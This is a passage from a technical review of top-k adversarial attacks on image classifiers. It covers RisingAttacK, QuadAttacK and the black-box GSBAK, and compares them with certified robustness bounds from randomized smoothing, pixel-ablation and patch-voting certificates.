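The FoM is less convincing. On ViT-B with K = 5, RisingAttacK fails in 43% of cases, while QuadAttacK almost never fails. RisingAttacK still gets an FoM of 1.8 because its perturbations are about a third of the size. The norms cover only successful attempts, so an attack that succeeds only on easy images can look more efficient than it is. Paniagua and colleagues acknowledge that norms are comparable only between attacks with similar success rates, but the FoM uses them even when the success rates differ.

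The ratio is also unreliable when the rival attack almost never succeeds. With 30 steps and K = 30 on ResNet-50, RisingAttacK succeeded in 11 of 5,000 cases (0.22%) and QuadAttacK in none, so the FoM is infinite. On ViT-B with K = 20, QuadAttacK had two successes and the FoM is 1,611.

Even for ordinary values, the result depends on which attack comes first in the formula. For DenseNet-121 with K = 1 and 30 steps, RisingAttacK scores 1.27 against QuadAttacK. The reverse comparison gives 0.97 rather than 1/1.27, or 0.79, because the score is an average of several ratios, and inverting each ratio before averaging is not the same as inverting the average. As a result, two attacks could each score above 1 against the other.

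A plot of success rate against perturbation size avoids these problems. Paniagua and colleagues used such plots in 2023 to compare QuadAttacK with adversarial distillation. The optimality score of Cinà and colleagues is another option, because it counts a failure as a large perturbation instead of leaving it out.

With the same number of steps, RisingAttacK took 43 seconds per image at K = 30 on ViT-B, while QuadAttacK took five. The success rates also depend on the exact network. QuadAttacK's rate for ResNet-50 at K = 20 was 25.5% in the 2023 experiments but 83.4% in the 2025 ones. The two sets of experiments used trained networks from different software libraries, which may explain the gap.

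### GSBAK: top-k attacks without gradients

The attacks above all need the network's gradients. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, developed an attack for a black-box setting, where the attacker can submit images and see only the probabilities of all classes. The attack, written here as GSBAK, adds small random patterns to the image and estimates a gradient from how the probabilities change. It follows this gradient until the image meets the goal, then makes semicircular searches along the boundary for a successful image closer to the original.

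For an untargeted attack, GSBAK tries to raise the probability of the Kth-highest wrong class above that of the true class. For a targeted attack, it has to fill the top K with a chosen set of classes in any order. Reza and colleagues took each set from the network's top K predictions for another photo. On ResNet-50, the success rates within several limits on the L2 norm were:

| K | Untargeted, norm up to 1 | Untargeted, norm up to 4 | Set-based, norm up to 2 | Set-based, norm up to 6 |
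|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 100% | 69.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 100% | 46.8% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 99.6% | 33.8% | 92.8% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 99.4% | 22.0% | 81.4% |

The untargeted attack could make up to 30,000 queries per image and the targeted one up to 40,000. The success rate falls as K grows, and it falls much faster for the set-based goal. At the larger norm limits, the untargeted rates are all close to 100%, so they hardly show the effect of K.

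GSBAK usually beats Square Attack, an earlier black-box method that Reza and colleagues adapted to the top-K goal. For untargeted attacks with K = 4 and a norm limit of 1, GSBAK succeeded 61.3% of the time and Square Attack 30.0%. With only 1,000 queries and a norm limit of 4, however, Square Attack had the higher success rate, 41.3% compared with 34.2% for GSBAK.

The ordered and set-based rates cannot be compared with untargeted ASR@k, because they require particular classes at the top. GSBAK's untargeted rates use the same success rule as ASR@k, but they are not comparable with a normal ASR@k curve either. Reza and colleagues ran a separate attack for each K, while an ASR@k curve normally comes from checking one set of attacked images at every k. Tuning the attack for each K should give higher rates.

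### Randomized smoothing and the top-k certificate

Even if a strong attack fails on an image, a better one might succeed, so the failure doesn't prove that the image is safe. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can remove the true class from the top k.

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) derived the first such certificate for randomized smoothing in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one. It adds random Gaussian noise to each of many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on each one, and ranks the classes by how often they came up. A small perturbation has limited influence on these frequencies because it shifts the noisy copies only slightly compared with the spread of the noise.

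The certified radius R is the L2 norm below which the true class must stay in the top k. It solves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = smallest value of Φ(Φ⁻¹(Sₜ) + R/σ) / t, for t from 1 to k

The terms are as follows:

- p is a lower bound on the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the true label.
- Sₜ is an upper bound on the combined probability of t rival classes. To find them, take the k most probable wrong classes and keep the t least probable of those.
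- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The left side is the lowest probability to which a perturbation of size R could push the true class. To remove that class from the top k, an attacker must raise k rivals above it at the same time, and the right side is an upper limit on the probability of the weakest of those rivals. Any t rivals share their combined probability, so the weakest of them can have at most 1/t of it. The true class stays in the top k as long as the left side is larger.

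For example, suppose σ is 0.5, the true class has a probability of 0.6, and the next three classes have 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. For k = 1, only the class at 0.2 matters, and the certified radius is 0.27. For k = 3, the attacker must raise all three classes above the true class, including the one that starts at 0.05, so the certified radius is 0.485, nearly 80% larger.

Jia and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that can be guaranteed with Gaussian noise if nothing more is known about the original classifier. For any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities would no longer have the true class in its top k.

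In practice, nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so Jia and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Each certificate holds with at least 99.9% probability. Adding more noise lowers accuracy on clean images but makes certified accuracy fall more slowly as the radius grows.

### A ceiling on every attack

With σ = 0.5 and a ResNet-50 as the original classifier, the certified accuracies on ImageNet for perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.5 were 46.6% for the top one, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. Subtracting these from 100% gives the highest error rate that any attack within that budget could cause:

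| k | Certified accuracy | Highest possible top-k error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 42.2% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 37.2% |

So no attack within the budget, existing or future, can leave the true class outside the smoothed model's top five on more than 37.2% of the test images. That figure includes images where the true class was already outside the top five without an attack. The maximum success rate over images that start inside the top five is therefore different, and it depends on the model's clean accuracy.

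These values also limit the mean ICR, which equals 1 plus the sum of ASR@k over all k up to 999. ASR@k can't exceed 53.4% for k = 1 and 2, 42.2% for k = 3 and 4, or 37.2% from k = 5 onwards, so the mean ICR is at most 373. This limit is loose because it is calculated as if every image without a top-5 certificate ends with its true class in last place, and certificates for larger k would tighten it.

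The certificate's L2 budget of 0.5 is small compared with the budgets in most of the attack experiments. On a 224 by 224 image, an L∞ budget of 16/255 allows an L2 norm of up to about 24. An L2 limit of 0.5 covers every perturbation within an L∞ budget only if that budget is at most about a third of one step on the 255 scale. The certificate therefore sets no useful limit on the PGD and I-FGSM attacks that produced the high ICRs.

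The bound is more relevant to attacks that look for small perturbations. On an undefended ResNet-50 with random targets, Zhang and Wu's long CW search ranked the target class first on every image, using perturbations with a mean L2 norm of 0.52. Against the smoothed model, any attack with an L2 norm below 0.5 leaves the true class first on at least 46.6% of images.

The proven upper limit on the worst possible error applies only to the smoothed model, not to the ResNet-50 inside it. Running kFool or a similar attack on the smoothed model would give a lower limit to compare with it. Tursynbek and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so their results don't show how close the two limits are.

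### Certificates for altered pixels and patches

Some attackers make large changes to a small part of the image, which an L2 limit describes poorly. Changing five colour pixels from black to white, for example, gives an L2 norm of about 3.9. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides a certificate for this case. The method keeps a random selection of pixels and blanks out the rest, instead of adding noise, then labels the result with the original classifier. It repeats this many times and ranks the classes by frequency.

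If an attacker changes r pixels, most of the random selections may contain none of them. Let q be the probability that a selection includes at least one altered pixel. The true class is certain to stay in the top k if

p − q > smallest value of (Sₜ + q) / t, for t from 1 to k

Here p and Sₜ are defined as before, but over random selections instead of noisy copies. The attacker can take at most q from the true class and add at most q to the rival classes, again as a combined total. For k above 1, the certified number of pixels is within one of the best possible.

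On ImageNet, the certified top-3 accuracy was 69.2% when an attacker could change any five pixels to any values, so no such attack can cause a top-3 error above 30.8%. Converting the earlier L2 certificate to the same task gave a certified accuracy of 9.0%. A certificate designed for a different kind of change can therefore greatly understate a model's robustness.

A patch attack changes everything inside one region of an image, like a sticker on an object. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed CostCert, a top-k certificate against such attacks, in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*. The underlying defence cuts the image into many partial views, and the classifier casts one vote for each. A patch of limited size can appear in only some views, so the attacker controls only some of the votes.

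Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with earlier certificates through an example with 17 votes: nine for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". Suppose a patch overlaps three of the views that voted "panda", leaving "panda" with six votes the attacker cannot change. The attacker could give the other three to either "dog" or "cat", raising that class to seven. The older method checks each rival separately, so it counts both as able to overtake "panda" and certifies "panda" only for the top three.

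But the attacker can't use the same three votes twice. Bringing both rivals level with "panda" would take two votes each, or four in total. CostCert adds up the votes needed and compares the total with the number the attacker controls. Four is more than three, so "panda" must stay in the top two for this patch position. A full certificate repeats the check for every possible position.

On ImageNet, CostCert kept a certified accuracy of up to 57.3% against a patch 96 pixels wide, which covers about 18% of a 224 by 224 image. The certified accuracy of PatchGuard, the previous best method, had already dropped to zero.

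Zhou and colleagues also recorded the smallest k for which PatchGuard could certify each image. This k is a guaranteed limit on the image's ICR, since no patch of the given size can push the true class below rank k. With patches 16 pixels wide, the mean was 199 but the median was 1, and the median was still 1 with patches twice as wide. At both sizes, then, the true class was guaranteed to stay in first place for at least half the images. The high mean came from the remaining images, many of which must have had very weak guarantees or none at all.
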